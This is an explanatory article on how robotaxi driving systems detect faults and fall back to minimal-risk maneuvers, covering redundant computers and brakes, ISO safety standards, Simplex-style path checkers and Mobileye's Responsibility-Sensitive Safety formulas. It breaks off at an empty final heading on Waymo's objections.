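# Fallback Layers and Minimal-Risk Maneuvers in Robotaxi Driving Systems

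## How a modular driving system works and what happens when it cannot continue

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that drive it form its automated driving system (ADS), and some companies build the same kind of system for heavy trucks. Engineers train much of this software on recorded and simulated driving instead of writing its rules by hand. Learned software can be wrong in ways its makers did not foresee, and any machine can break, so developers add fallback layers, which are onboard mechanisms that check, override or replace the main driving software when something is wrong. The most visible is the minimal-risk maneuver, in which a vehicle that cannot continue pulls over or stops. Developers' public arguments for safety rest partly on these layers and partly on evidence about the learned software or the whole vehicle. How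 much they rely on each matters, because a mechanism that responds well to a failed sensor may not help when the software misjudges what a cyclist will do.

The largest US operator is Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) put its fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in 11 US cities, and Waymo (2026) reported more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a rival service in San Francisco until a crash in October 2023, after which California suspended its driverless permits. Cruise never resumed the driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in a vehicle it designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Aurora develops driverless freight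 trucks and began commercial runs in Texas in 2025. In China, the search company Baidu operates the Apollo Go robotaxi service, and Pony.ai, which works only on automated driving, runs robotaxis in several of the largest cities.

### A cyclist and a parked van

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 13 meters per second, about 30 miles per hour. A cyclist is riding near the curb 40 meters ahead at 5 meters per second, and a van is parked in the cyclist's way 20 meters beyond that. The cyclist will reach the van in four seconds and will probably swing out into the robotaxi's path. If the robotaxi has not slowed by then, it will be only 8 meters behind the cyclist.

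*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional driving software as a modular stack of perception, prediction, planning and control, in which each module passes its output to the next. The cycle repeats many times a second.

Perception receives camera images, radar returns, distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner) and usually a map made in advance. It produces a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and heading. In this example, the list holds a stationary van and a moving cyclist. According to a safety report that predates Waymo's current software (Waymo, 2020), perception also interprets the scene, for example by working out that cones have closed a lane.

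The prediction module takes the object list and produces several possible paths for each road user, usually each with a probability. The cyclist will probably swing left around the van, but might brake and wait behind it. Waymo's report gives a similar example, in which the software predicts that a cyclist whose lane ends at a construction site will move over.

The planning module uses the detected objects, their predicted paths and the route to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for each moment of the next few seconds. Near a cyclist, a sensible trajectory slows the robotaxi early and leaves the cyclist room. The control module turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and keeps correcting for the difference between where the vehicle should be and where it is.

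Perception came to rely on trained networks early, prediction followed, and planning is now adopting them too. Control usually still relies on conventional engineering. Waymo has also been merging its modules. It once used many specialized models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, but has moved to fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

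Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned components:

- A sensor fusion encoder takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces objects, labels for what is happening in the scene, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning comes from training.
- A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, takes in camera data and deals with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.
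- A world decoder takes in the output of both and produces predictions for other road users as well as trajectories for the robotaxi itself.

Prediction and planning now share a network. Waymo trains the components together, passing error signals back from the decoder to the other two, but it has kept the readable object list. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that engineers can use this list to compare the encoder's output with what was in the scene. Once the network produces a trajectory, a separate onboard layer verifies it.

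### Level 4 and the minimal risk condition

Engineers design a driving system for a stated range of streets, speeds, weather and hours, called its operational design domain (ODD). According to Waymo's 2020 report, the company's software will not plan a route outside the mapped area, and a vehicle caught in a sudden snowstorm should stop safely until conditions improve.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, provides the common vocabulary and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must stay ready to take over within seconds. At Level 4 the system drives within its ODD and also performs the fallback itself. Waymo built a Level 3 freeway system in 2012 and found in internal tests that people trusted it too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take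 over safely. A robotaxi cannot rely on a passenger to take over, because the passenger may be a child or asleep, or the car may be empty. Remote assistance does not provide a substitute driver either, since J3016 defines it as supplying information or advice while the ADS continues to do all the driving.

A Level 4 vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition unaided. J3016 defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that a person or the ADS brings about through the fallback, to lower the risk of a crash "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or return to its depot. If a catastrophe disables the ADS completely, J3016 provides for a separate function to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. A system that cannot reach a minimal risk condition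 by itself does not qualify as Level 4, but it does not violate J3016, which defines terms and imposes no requirements.

A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that this definition is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, any system that reliably stops, no matter where, qualifies as Level 4. The commentary proposes replacing the term with two others. The attainable condition is the best state a particular ADS can reach. The expected condition is the state a working ADS should reach given the rest of the vehicle and the road, normally one outside an active traffic lane.

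In one of its examples, a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, and stopping in the lane satisfies both terms because no driver could have done better. In another, a collision with a deer disables the sensors, and the vehicle can no longer tell whether the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then only attainable, and the ADS has failed. The distinction is useful for reading company documents because a promise always to reach a minimal risk condition may only be a promise always to stop. Stopping can also cause harm. Tandon and colleagues list a 2026 case in Austin, Texas, in which an automated vehicle reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew.

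### Three kinds of trouble

J3016 names two triggers for the fallback: a system failure, which it defines as a malfunction, and an exit from the ODD. A third kind of problem, which fits neither category, can also make a trip impossible or unwise to continue.

A fault is a component or program that has broken or stopped meeting its specification. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains the terms of ISO 26262, the standard on the functional safety of road vehicles. A fault can show up as an error, meaning a wrong value, and the error can lead to a failure, meaning the end of the intended behavior. For example, a weakening lidar laser is a fault, the missing distance points are an error, and the loss of the cyclist from the object list is a failure. Engineers can work out how each part of a vehicle breaks, and fit monitors and spares.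 Waymo's 2020 report describes thousands of checks every second.

A vehicle leaves its ODD when conditions around it change, such as when snow begins to fall, even though nothing in the vehicle has failed. The system can easily identify some of these changes from a map or a clock, but it can detect others only through its own perception. Under J3016, the ADS determines when a temporary change, such as a stretch of worn lane markings, has become serious enough for a fallback.

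A performance insufficiency is a wrong or inadequate output from a system in which nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers such cases and defines the term as a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behavior when particular conditions trigger it (ISO, 2022). In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO 26262 deals with departures from the intended function and assumes that the function itself is safe. ISO 21448 addresses whether that assumption holds, and singles out machine learning as an area where this matters.

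Almost identical symptoms can fall under different safety standards. Possenti and colleagues classify lens damage under ISO 26262 and fog under ISO 21448, though both may give the perception network the same blurred image of a cyclist.

### Why a wrong answer may trigger nothing

In the van example, suppose the prediction network gives a 95 percent probability that the cyclist will brake and wait, so the planner holds the robotaxi's speed. Four seconds later, the cyclist swings out 8 meters ahead. The robotaxi is closing at 8 meters per second, which leaves one second before a collision.

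Throughout those four seconds, every computer had power and every message arrived on time in the correct format, so a monitor that looks for dead sensors and crashed processes had no fault to detect. The network's confidence score didn't help because the same network had made the mistake. A backup computer running the same software on the same data would have made the same prediction. The system may still correct the error during ordinary driving, without any fallback, because the cycle keeps repeating and the cyclist's first sideways movement will change the forecast.

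J3016 defines normal operation as driving inside the ODD while no system failure is occurring, so a system that misjudges the cyclist is still in normal operation right up to the collision. ISO 21448 is broader and lets a fallback begin after "detection of a functional insufficiency" or of potentially hazardous behavior, but a misjudgment that goes undetected would still not trigger one.

Two Waymo recalls from 2026 show the difficulty in practice. NHTSA (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, described software in 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it. NHTSA did not identify a broken part. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the ODD as an interim remedy to exclude more conditions with a raised risk of flooding. The company could therefore address a performance insufficiency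 before it had a final fix. The other recall concerned freeway construction zones, and its remedy includes software for detecting that the vehicle is inside one (NHTSA, 2026). The system cannot start a fallback in response to a construction zone until it detects the zone.

### The layers in outline

The fallback layers differ in what sets them off:

- Backup hardware takes over after a fault. Waymo's two onboard computers, for instance, run in parallel so that either can replace the other, as TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis* reports.
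- Path checkers test a planned trajectory against limits or rules before the vehicle follows it.
- Independent collision-avoidance systems watch the road with their own perception and brake when the main software misses something.
- Minimal-risk maneuvers bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition after a monitor, a checker or the main software has called for one.

Of these, a path checker and a collision-avoidance system might protect against the error with the cyclist, because they examine the plan or the road without waiting for a diagnosis. The path checker is less likely to help if it uses the cyclist forecast from the network that made the error. The collision-avoidance system may have only that last second to act.

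### Guarantees and safety cases

A stronger remedy would be a proven bound on the learned module's errors over a stated set of inputs. For a module f, a set of inputs X and a largest tolerable error ε, the proof would show that the error of f(x) is at most ε for every x in X. A weaker guarantee is that, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the error exceeds ε with at most some small probability δ. For perception, the guarantee might be that the reported position of any unobscured cyclist within 50 meters is correct to half a meter. X is hard to define because nobody has a formal description of every image a street can produce, and the proof does not cover inputs outside X. Prediction is harder still because the cyclist can move in more than one way. Miles driven provide a different kind of evidence, an estimate of how often the whole vehicle crashes under the conditions in which it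 drove. How to turn that vehicle-level figure into a requirement for one module is an unsettled problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO 21448 suggests this breakdown for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it.

Developers offer a safety case instead, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known standard for safety cases in this field is UL 4600, which Waymo (2020) summarizes in a paper on its safety methodologies. The developer states its goals, argues that the vehicle meets them and attaches the evidence, but the standard doesn't prescribe a design method. To support a claim that the robotaxi stops safely after losing its main computer, engineers might cut the power to that computer in tests. The evidence that it avoids cyclists might be simulations, crash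 statistics or a second braking system that backs up the first. None of this evidence requires a proven bound on the network that predicts what the cyclist will do.

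## Backup computers, brakes and steering, and how faults are detected

When a robotaxi's main computer fails on the road, the vehicle must detect the failure, work out how serious it is, hand control to something that still works, and then drive within the limits of whatever remains. Remote assistance supplies only advice, so the backup for a broken computer has to be inside the vehicle.

### From detection to handover

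Fault detection begins with health signals. A computer might send a short "heartbeat" message every few milliseconds, and if several in a row fail to arrive, another device treats the computer as failed. A processor can keep sending heartbeats while producing wrong results, so engineers also check its output. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker et al., 2018), a study for NHTSA, lists common methods. Two sensors can measure the same quantity, and an auxiliary processor can check the main one. A sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents, so the receiver can recognize a corrupted message. Periodic self-tests look for latent faults, which cause no trouble until something else breaks. For example, a car with a failed backup brake controller stops normally until the main controller fails too.

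A mismatch between two measurements shows that something is wrong, but not which measurement to reject. If one inertial sensor reports that the car is turning and another that it is going straight, a third sensor or a self-test is needed to identify the wrong reading. Diagnosis also has to combine symptoms from different parts of the vehicle. Zoox (2021) describes a "robot monitor" that tracks the health of the hardware, software and firmware (the low-level code inside components). When a sensor's performance drops, the monitor can start a cleaning system, slow the vehicle or stop it. Because the Zoox vehicle has no fixed front or back, the monitor can also restrict it to the direction of travel in which the weak sensor matters less. Aurora's trucks have a fault manager that does similar work.

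Because monitors can also fail, Zoox uses an executive motion unit and a backup motion unit that constantly check each other for failures. Each has its own power system and can coordinate all necessary steering and speed functions.

Waymo keeps its secondary computer running in the background so that it can take over quickly. A computer that first had to start up, load its software and find the vehicle's position would be little use at speed. A faulty part also has to disconnect, because two computers could otherwise send the brakes conflicting commands. In Zoox's vehicle, a malfunctioning high-voltage battery likewise disconnects itself, and the other battery powers the whole vehicle.

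How the vehicle drives after a fault depends on what still works. In 2020, Waymo described two cases. After a severe and total system failure, lower-level computers apply the brakes. After a milder loss of performance, the ordinary driving software stays in control and drives the vehicle to a suitable place, such as a side street where roadside assistance can reach it.

### Half a second at freeway speed

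At 29 meters per second, about 65 miles per hour, a robotaxi travels 14.5 meters during a half-second handover. Suppose a stationary truck comes into view 70 meters ahead just as the main computer fails. If the robotaxi can brake at 6 meters per second squared, it needs 29² / (2 × 6), or about 70 meters, to stop. It would just avoid the truck if its computer were working and reacted at once. If it doesn't slow down during the handover, it hits the truck at about 13 meters per second, or 30 miles per hour.

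A gap in steering does less harm at first, but the error grows with the square of the distance traveled. If a car goes straight where the road bends with a radius of r meters, it drifts sideways by roughly d² / 2r meters after d meters. On a bend with a 500-meter radius, the car drifts 0.2 meters after half a second and 3.4 meters after two seconds, which is nearly the width of a freeway lane.

The fault tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the hazard it can cause. Detection, diagnosis and handover must all fit within it. People are often too slow to take over in that time. Brewer and colleagues cite research in which a disengaged driver took about 0.7 seconds to begin steering after a warning, and other studies in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. The car in this example travels 290 meters in 10 seconds.

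### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Brewer and colleagues call a system fail-safe if it detects any single electronic fault and moves to a safe state, which may mean switching itself off. A fail-operational system keeps every safety-essential function after its first fault. Two controllers are enough for a fail-safe design, because the system can shut down whenever they disagree. A fail-operational design also has to identify which controller is still working correctly and keep using it. If it then has no spare left, it becomes only fail-safe, and the next fault will shut it down.

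Conventional cars can use fail-safe electronics because the driver compensates for the functions lost in a failure. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) describes a safe state for serious faults that turns off every electronic brake feature and leaves the driver with the mechanical brake. The US brake standard is also written for cars with a driver. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, it measures stopping distance from the moment a foot applies force to the brake control, whereas a driverless car brakes in response to an electronic message.

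If a robotaxi turned off its brake electronics, nobody would be there to press the pedal. Its steering also has to keep working during the stop so that it can follow a bend or reach the shoulder. Duplicating only the brakes and steering would achieve little, because both need electrical power and a computer to command them. Waymo said in its 2020 paper that it specified duplicate braking and steering actuators, the devices that physically apply the brakes and turn the wheels, because of the failure rates of the single systems then available.

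Waymo and Zoox describe these backups:

| Function | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Two systems, either of which can stop the vehicle | Two control units, plus an electronic parking brake under separate control |
| Steering | Duplicate motor drive with independent controllers and separate power supplies | Steering at both ends of the vehicle, either of which can work alone |
| Power | Independent sources for each critical driving system | Two high-voltage batteries, either of which can supply either drive motor, plus two 12-volt packs |
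| Computing | A primary and a secondary computer | Two motion units that check each other |

The 12-volt packs supply power in the unlikely case that both of Zoox's large batteries or both power converters fail. They hold enough energy for the vehicle to pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors. In 2021 Zoox described fail-operational design as a goal to meet as far as possible. A more recent EVMagz summary of the company's safety features lists steering, braking, power, sensors and connectivity as redundant.

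Waymo has changed the role of its second computer. In 2020, it described a backup that could bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main computer failed. *A look under our trunk* (Waymo, 2026) compares the current design to "two independent engines". The two sides normally operate as one unit, running full workloads in parallel, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. This could be a much better fallback, because a computer that can do all the driving can leave a freeway and find a side street, while a more limited one might have to stop in the lane. Waymo calls the takeover seamless but doesn't give a handover time or say whether the remaining computer would finish the trip or look for the nearest safe place to stop.

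### How ISO 26262 sets a braking requirement

Duplicating every part would be expensive, so engineers need a way to decide which failures deserve the most protection. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, does this by rating hazards. Engineers take a malfunction, place it in a driving situation and score three things:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that may well be fatal.
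- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the people involved would find it difficult or impossible to avoid the harm.

A table in the standard converts the scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. When every score is at least 1, the level depends only on their total: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. A lower total gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management.

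Becker and colleagues apply this to a driver who brakes hard on a moderate bend in heavy traffic, at 40 to 100 kilometers per hour. A brake malfunction leaves the driver unable to control the car's speed. The resulting collision could kill someone (S3), the situation makes up more than 10 percent of driving time (E4), and the driver could do little to avoid the collision (C3). These scores total 10, so the hazard is rated D. The study covers 201 driving scenarios and assigns each hazard its worst rating across them.

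The hazard then becomes a safety goal, "prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions", which carries the same level D. The study derives 198 requirements for the brake system from eight such goals. A robotaxi developer might require that, if the main brake controller stops responding, the second controller must produce a stated deceleration within a stated number of milliseconds. Engineers can test a requirement like this by disconnecting the main controller while the car is braking.

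The controllability score is hard to apply to a vehicle without a driver. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for Levels 4 and 5, so they assumed C3 throughout. A severe, common malfunction that a driver could easily correct (S3, E4, C1) rates B, but it rates D if nobody can correct it. A part good enough for an ordinary car may therefore need a backup in a robotaxi.

Waymo uses ISO 26262 more loosely. In its 2020 paper, Waymo says the standard offers significant insights but is an imperfect fit for Level 4, where the range of road conditions needs special attention and hazards can come from interactions between systems.

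### How Zoox looks for faults and tests its responses

Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). The company's text, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, explains how Zoox applies ISO 26262 to what it calls the robot platform, meaning the sensors, computers, actuator controllers and firmware. Zoox derives safety goals from a hazard analysis, each with an integrity level, and turns them into requirements for the individual parts. To check the design, it goes through the known hardware faults and estimates how well the vehicle's diagnostics would catch them. It also uses fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event, such as losing all braking, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

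A fault tree can show that a backup reduces risk less than it seems to. Suppose each of two brake controllers fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail together on only one trip in 100 million. If both controllers draw power from a single supply that fails on one trip in a million, the vehicle will lose its brakes about 100 times as often. A supply failure like this is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent layers. Giving the second controller its own supply would help, but adding a third controller on the shared supply would barely reduce the risk.

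Zoox also analyzes how the platform reaches a safe state after each fault, then tests this process by injecting faults. In software-in-the-loop tests, the vehicle's code runs in a simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real components to a simulated vehicle, so engineers can break a connection or send false sensor readings without endangering anyone. Zoox then tests the whole vehicle on a closed course. These tests provide strong evidence about the faults engineers thought to inject, but weaker evidence about others. Zoox also uses the results to estimate overall collision risk. The Next Web (2026) notes that Zoox does not publish its fleet's estimated risk or how much safer than a human driver the fleet has to be, so outsiders can follow the method but cannot check the result.

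### When both computers make the same mistake

A second computer can sometimes reveal an error in a learned model's output. If a damaged memory chip corrupts the model on one computer, that computer may stop detecting a cyclist that the other still detects. The vehicle can then respond to the difference between the two outputs.

Duplicating a computer protects against faults but not against performance insufficiencies, because two healthy computers running the same model on the same sensor data will produce the same output even when the model is wrong, as with the cyclist and the parked van. Comparing their outputs would make matters worse if anyone took a match as evidence that the model was right.

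Running a different model on each computer would help only in part. If their outputs differed, the vehicle would still need a way to tell which was right. Models trained on similar data may also miss the same things, as may two separate perception systems. Waymo does not say whether its two computers run the same models. It says its onboard models are smaller "students" trained to reproduce the abilities of larger ones, a process it calls distillation. Students can also learn the larger models' errors.

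Waymo's 2020 paper argues for the safety of the hardware and the driving software separately. For the hardware, it relies mainly on setting requirements and verifying that each part meets them, a method that suits parts with predictable behavior. Because the driving software has to handle an endless variety of road situations, the paper uses hazard analysis, scenario tests and large-scale simulation to assess it.

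In July 2026, Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*. Worn or badly made parts often affect only some of the vehicles in a recall, but this defect was present in all of them. It could occur even if the backup batteries, brakes and motion units all worked properly. Zoox corrected it with a software update.

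## Checks on the planned path before the vehicle follows it

A path checker may stop a dangerous plan even when every computer is working properly. In the general design, a complex and often learned planner proposes a trajectory, and the checker, a much simpler program, tests it against limits such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. The vehicle follows the trajectory if it passes. Otherwise, the checker may correct it, switch to another proposal or substitute a maneuver that engineers have analyzed in advance, such as firm braking in the lane.

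Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will always plan safely, but a checker may consist of a few formulas, which are easier to verify. If the checker and the substitute maneuver are sound, the vehicle should stay safe whatever path the network outputs.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they wanted to test new controllers and install updates on safety-critical machines while the machines were running. A high-performance controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler backup controller when the first is about to cause harm. In the original version, engineers certify the monitor and the backup before use, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture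 for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains.

Researchers still build on Simplex for learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities. A robotaxi's backup might do nothing except brake.

Runtime assurance is a broader term for systems that filter a controller's commands in this way. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe how, in May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up. The system did not need to identify the reason the pilot had stopped flying properly. Similarly, engineers can retrain a robotaxi's planner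 without verifying the checker again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

A checker also has to act early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in what they call the constraint set, the states that break no rule at that moment, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time. When a vehicle is in the safe set, its backup maneuver can keep it there at every later time, within the limits of its brakes and steering. A checker should therefore accept a stretch of path only if the backup maneuver will still work at the end of it.

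For the guarantee to hold, the checker must be correct, its inputs must be true, and a safe alternative must always exist.

Researchers have made the most progress on correctness. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that a set of following-distance rules prevents collisions. The proof also applies to the Python code generated from the rules.

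Accurate inputs are harder to ensure, because they include the physical model as well as the object list. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. For example, if a checker assumes dry-road braking, its guarantee won't hold on ice.

Engineers usually prove in advance that the backup controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, the method prevented collisions within groups of simulated F-16s even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

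### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules for checking a driving plan come from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence of safety. They put the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving and proposed a target a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would require driving those hours again. Waymo's driverless total in mid-2026 was about 1 percent of that distance.

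Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense rules in mathematical form:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that each formal rule combines a condition that the vehicle can check from current positions and speeds with a "proper response", usually a way of braking. If the condition holds when the response begins, no collision will follow, provided that other road users stay within stated limits.

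The simplest rule applies to one car following another in the same lane. The minimum safe gap between them is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- v is the speed of the robotaxi, which is behind.
- u is the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the robotaxi's response time.
- a is the robotaxi's greatest possible acceleration during that response time.
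- b is the braking rate that the robotaxi will at least achieve afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead, and is greater than b.

The formula describes a worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes at rate B and travels u²/(2B) before it stops. The robotaxi is accelerating at rate a and covers vρ + ½aρ² before its brakes take effect. By then its speed is v + ρa, so it needs a further (v + ρa)²/(2b) to stop.

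Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 meters per second, about 34 miles per hour, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 meters per second squared. The robotaxi covers 7.75 meters while responding and 32 meters while braking. The car ahead covers about 14.1 meters while braking, so the safe gap is about 25.7 meters.

The proof only has to compare the cars' positions at the start and after both have stopped. The robotaxi brakes more gently than the car ahead, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both are stationary. The smallest gap must therefore occur at one of those two moments. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole trip by induction. The robotaxi sets off with a safe gap. Whenever the gap falls to the minimum safe distance, the robotaxi makes the proper response until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, so no collision can occur during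 these responses or between them.

Hasuo shows how RSS fits the Simplex design. The monitor checks the gap against the RSS safe distance, and the backup controller brakes when the gap is about to become too short. Control returns to the main planner if the gap recovers.

Mobileye considers predicting human behavior unworkable, so RSS assumes the worst case within set limits instead of forecasting what a particular driver will do. This could help with the cyclist and the parked van. With the values above, a robotaxi moving at 13 meters per second needs a gap of 29.7 meters behind a cyclist moving at 5 meters per second. The gap would shrink to that size after about 1.3 seconds, well before the cyclist swings out, and the robotaxi would brake even if its network predicted that the cyclist would wait.

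However, the full version of RSS requires a response only when the sideways distance is also too small, because otherwise a car could never overtake a cyclist. The check would therefore act early only if its sideways margin allowed for the swerve.

The rules also cover only the situations they were written for. A following-distance rule, for instance, would not have kept Waymo's vehicles out of standing water. Hasuo notes that each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and that there is a huge number of scenarios. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) added proofs for a vehicle that has to pull over, using several layers of Simplex with stronger and weaker guarantees. In situations without a rule, the vehicle relies on the main planner.

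### When perception misjudges a speed

The formula is only as good as its inputs. In the example above, suppose perception reports that the car ahead is travelling at 15 meters per second. The checker will accept a gap of 25.7 meters, whatever the car's true speed:

| True speed of the car ahead | Gap actually needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 25.7 m | None |
| 14 m/s | 27.5 m | 1.8 m |
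| 10 m/s | 33.5 m | 7.8 m |
| Stationary | 39.8 m | 14.1 m |

If the true speed is 10 meters per second and the worst case occurs, the robotaxi will hit the stopped car at about 8 meters per second (18 miles per hour), even though the checker followed its rule correctly. The opposite error is usually less dangerous. If the car is traveling at 15 meters per second and perception reports 10, the checker requires a gap of 33.5 meters and may brake unnecessarily.

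*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly distinguishes between missed objects and false alarms in object detection. Missed objects are the main concern because false alarms make the ride uncomfortable but don't cause crashes as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. If perception misses the car ahead completely, the checker can't test the gap to that car.

One remedy is to assume the worst speed consistent with the measurement. If perception reports 15 meters per second, give or take 2, the checker can use 13, and the required gap grows to 29.2 meters. This doesn't help when the true speed lies outside the stated range.

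Mobileye makes a separate argument about perception. Its cameras form one subsystem and its lidar and radar another, and it reasons that the chance of both missing an object is the product of their individual chances. This is true only if their errors are independent, and thick smoke, for example, could weaken both. When three sensors give conflicting answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard, Mobileye proposes following the majority. If each sensor is wrong with probability ε and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability at most about 3ε².

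Voting doesn't work for tasks such as locating the lane, because three systems may each produce a different result. For these cases, Mobileye proposes a primary system, a "guardian" that checks whether the primary system's result is valid, and a fallback system whose result the vehicle uses if the primary's is invalid. This applies the proposer-and-checker design to perception.

The separation matters for Mobileye's safety claims. The company aims for zero crashes caused by the vehicle's driving decisions, but for perception it aims only to make errors as rare as possible. The collision in the example above would count as a perception error, so the vehicle could still meet the first goal.

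### Nvidia's Safety Force Field and Aurora's invariants

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a rival to RSS from the chip company Nvidia. In the Safety Force Field, every road user has a "claimed set", a region of space and time that it may need to stop. A car's set covers everything between its hardest possible braking and the gentlest braking that its safety procedure permits. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must apply their safety procedures or do something that reduces the overlap at least as well. A car with another close behind it does not have to brake, because braking would increase the overlap.

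The proof works because a claimed set never grows while its owner follows the safety procedure. If everyone complies in time, the sets never overlap and nobody collides.

The Safety Force Field considers forward and sideways movement together. Nistér and colleagues give the example of a car edging diagonally into a congested lane. It may be too close to the car behind both lengthwise and sideways, so a rule that requires at least one of those distances to be safe would forbid the move. They also put traffic law in a separate layer, so that a misread sign cannot switch off basic collision avoidance. A car stopped in the middle of an intersection can therefore still satisfy the Safety Force Field. According to Nvidia's documentation, the software corrects an unsafe control command to a safe one.

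Mobileye saw little new in Nvidia's system, and wrote in *Innovation Requires Originality* that reading the paper on it had felt like "looking in the mirror". Both companies' methods do rest on the same basic principle, that nobody will collide if everyone starts braking in time.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, builds fixed rules into how its system chooses a path. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, chief executive Urmson (2024) calls these rules "invariants" and gives stopping at red lights as an example. Outside these rules, the system learns from expert drivers.

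*AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes a system in which, many times a second, one part of the software proposes a broad set of paths and another ranks them. The proposer leaves out paths that a truck could not physically drive. The ranker applies more complicated requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. Many of these invariants cover rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way on an interstate, for which even expert drivers may provide few good examples to learn from.

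Bagnell points out that engineers can write the invariant "don't depart the roadway" only if the software has a meaningful internal concept of a roadway. The truck must also locate the roadway correctly. If its perception system places the edge of the road a meter too far to the right, the truck could satisfy the invariant and still drive onto the grass.

Outsiders can check the mathematics that Mobileye and Nvidia have published. Aurora gives examples of its invariants but no full list or formulas, and Bagnell doesn't say what the truck does if every proposed path breaks one. Aurora's approach differs from classic Simplex, in which a separate monitor hands control to a separate backup.

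### Waymo's objections to formal distance rules

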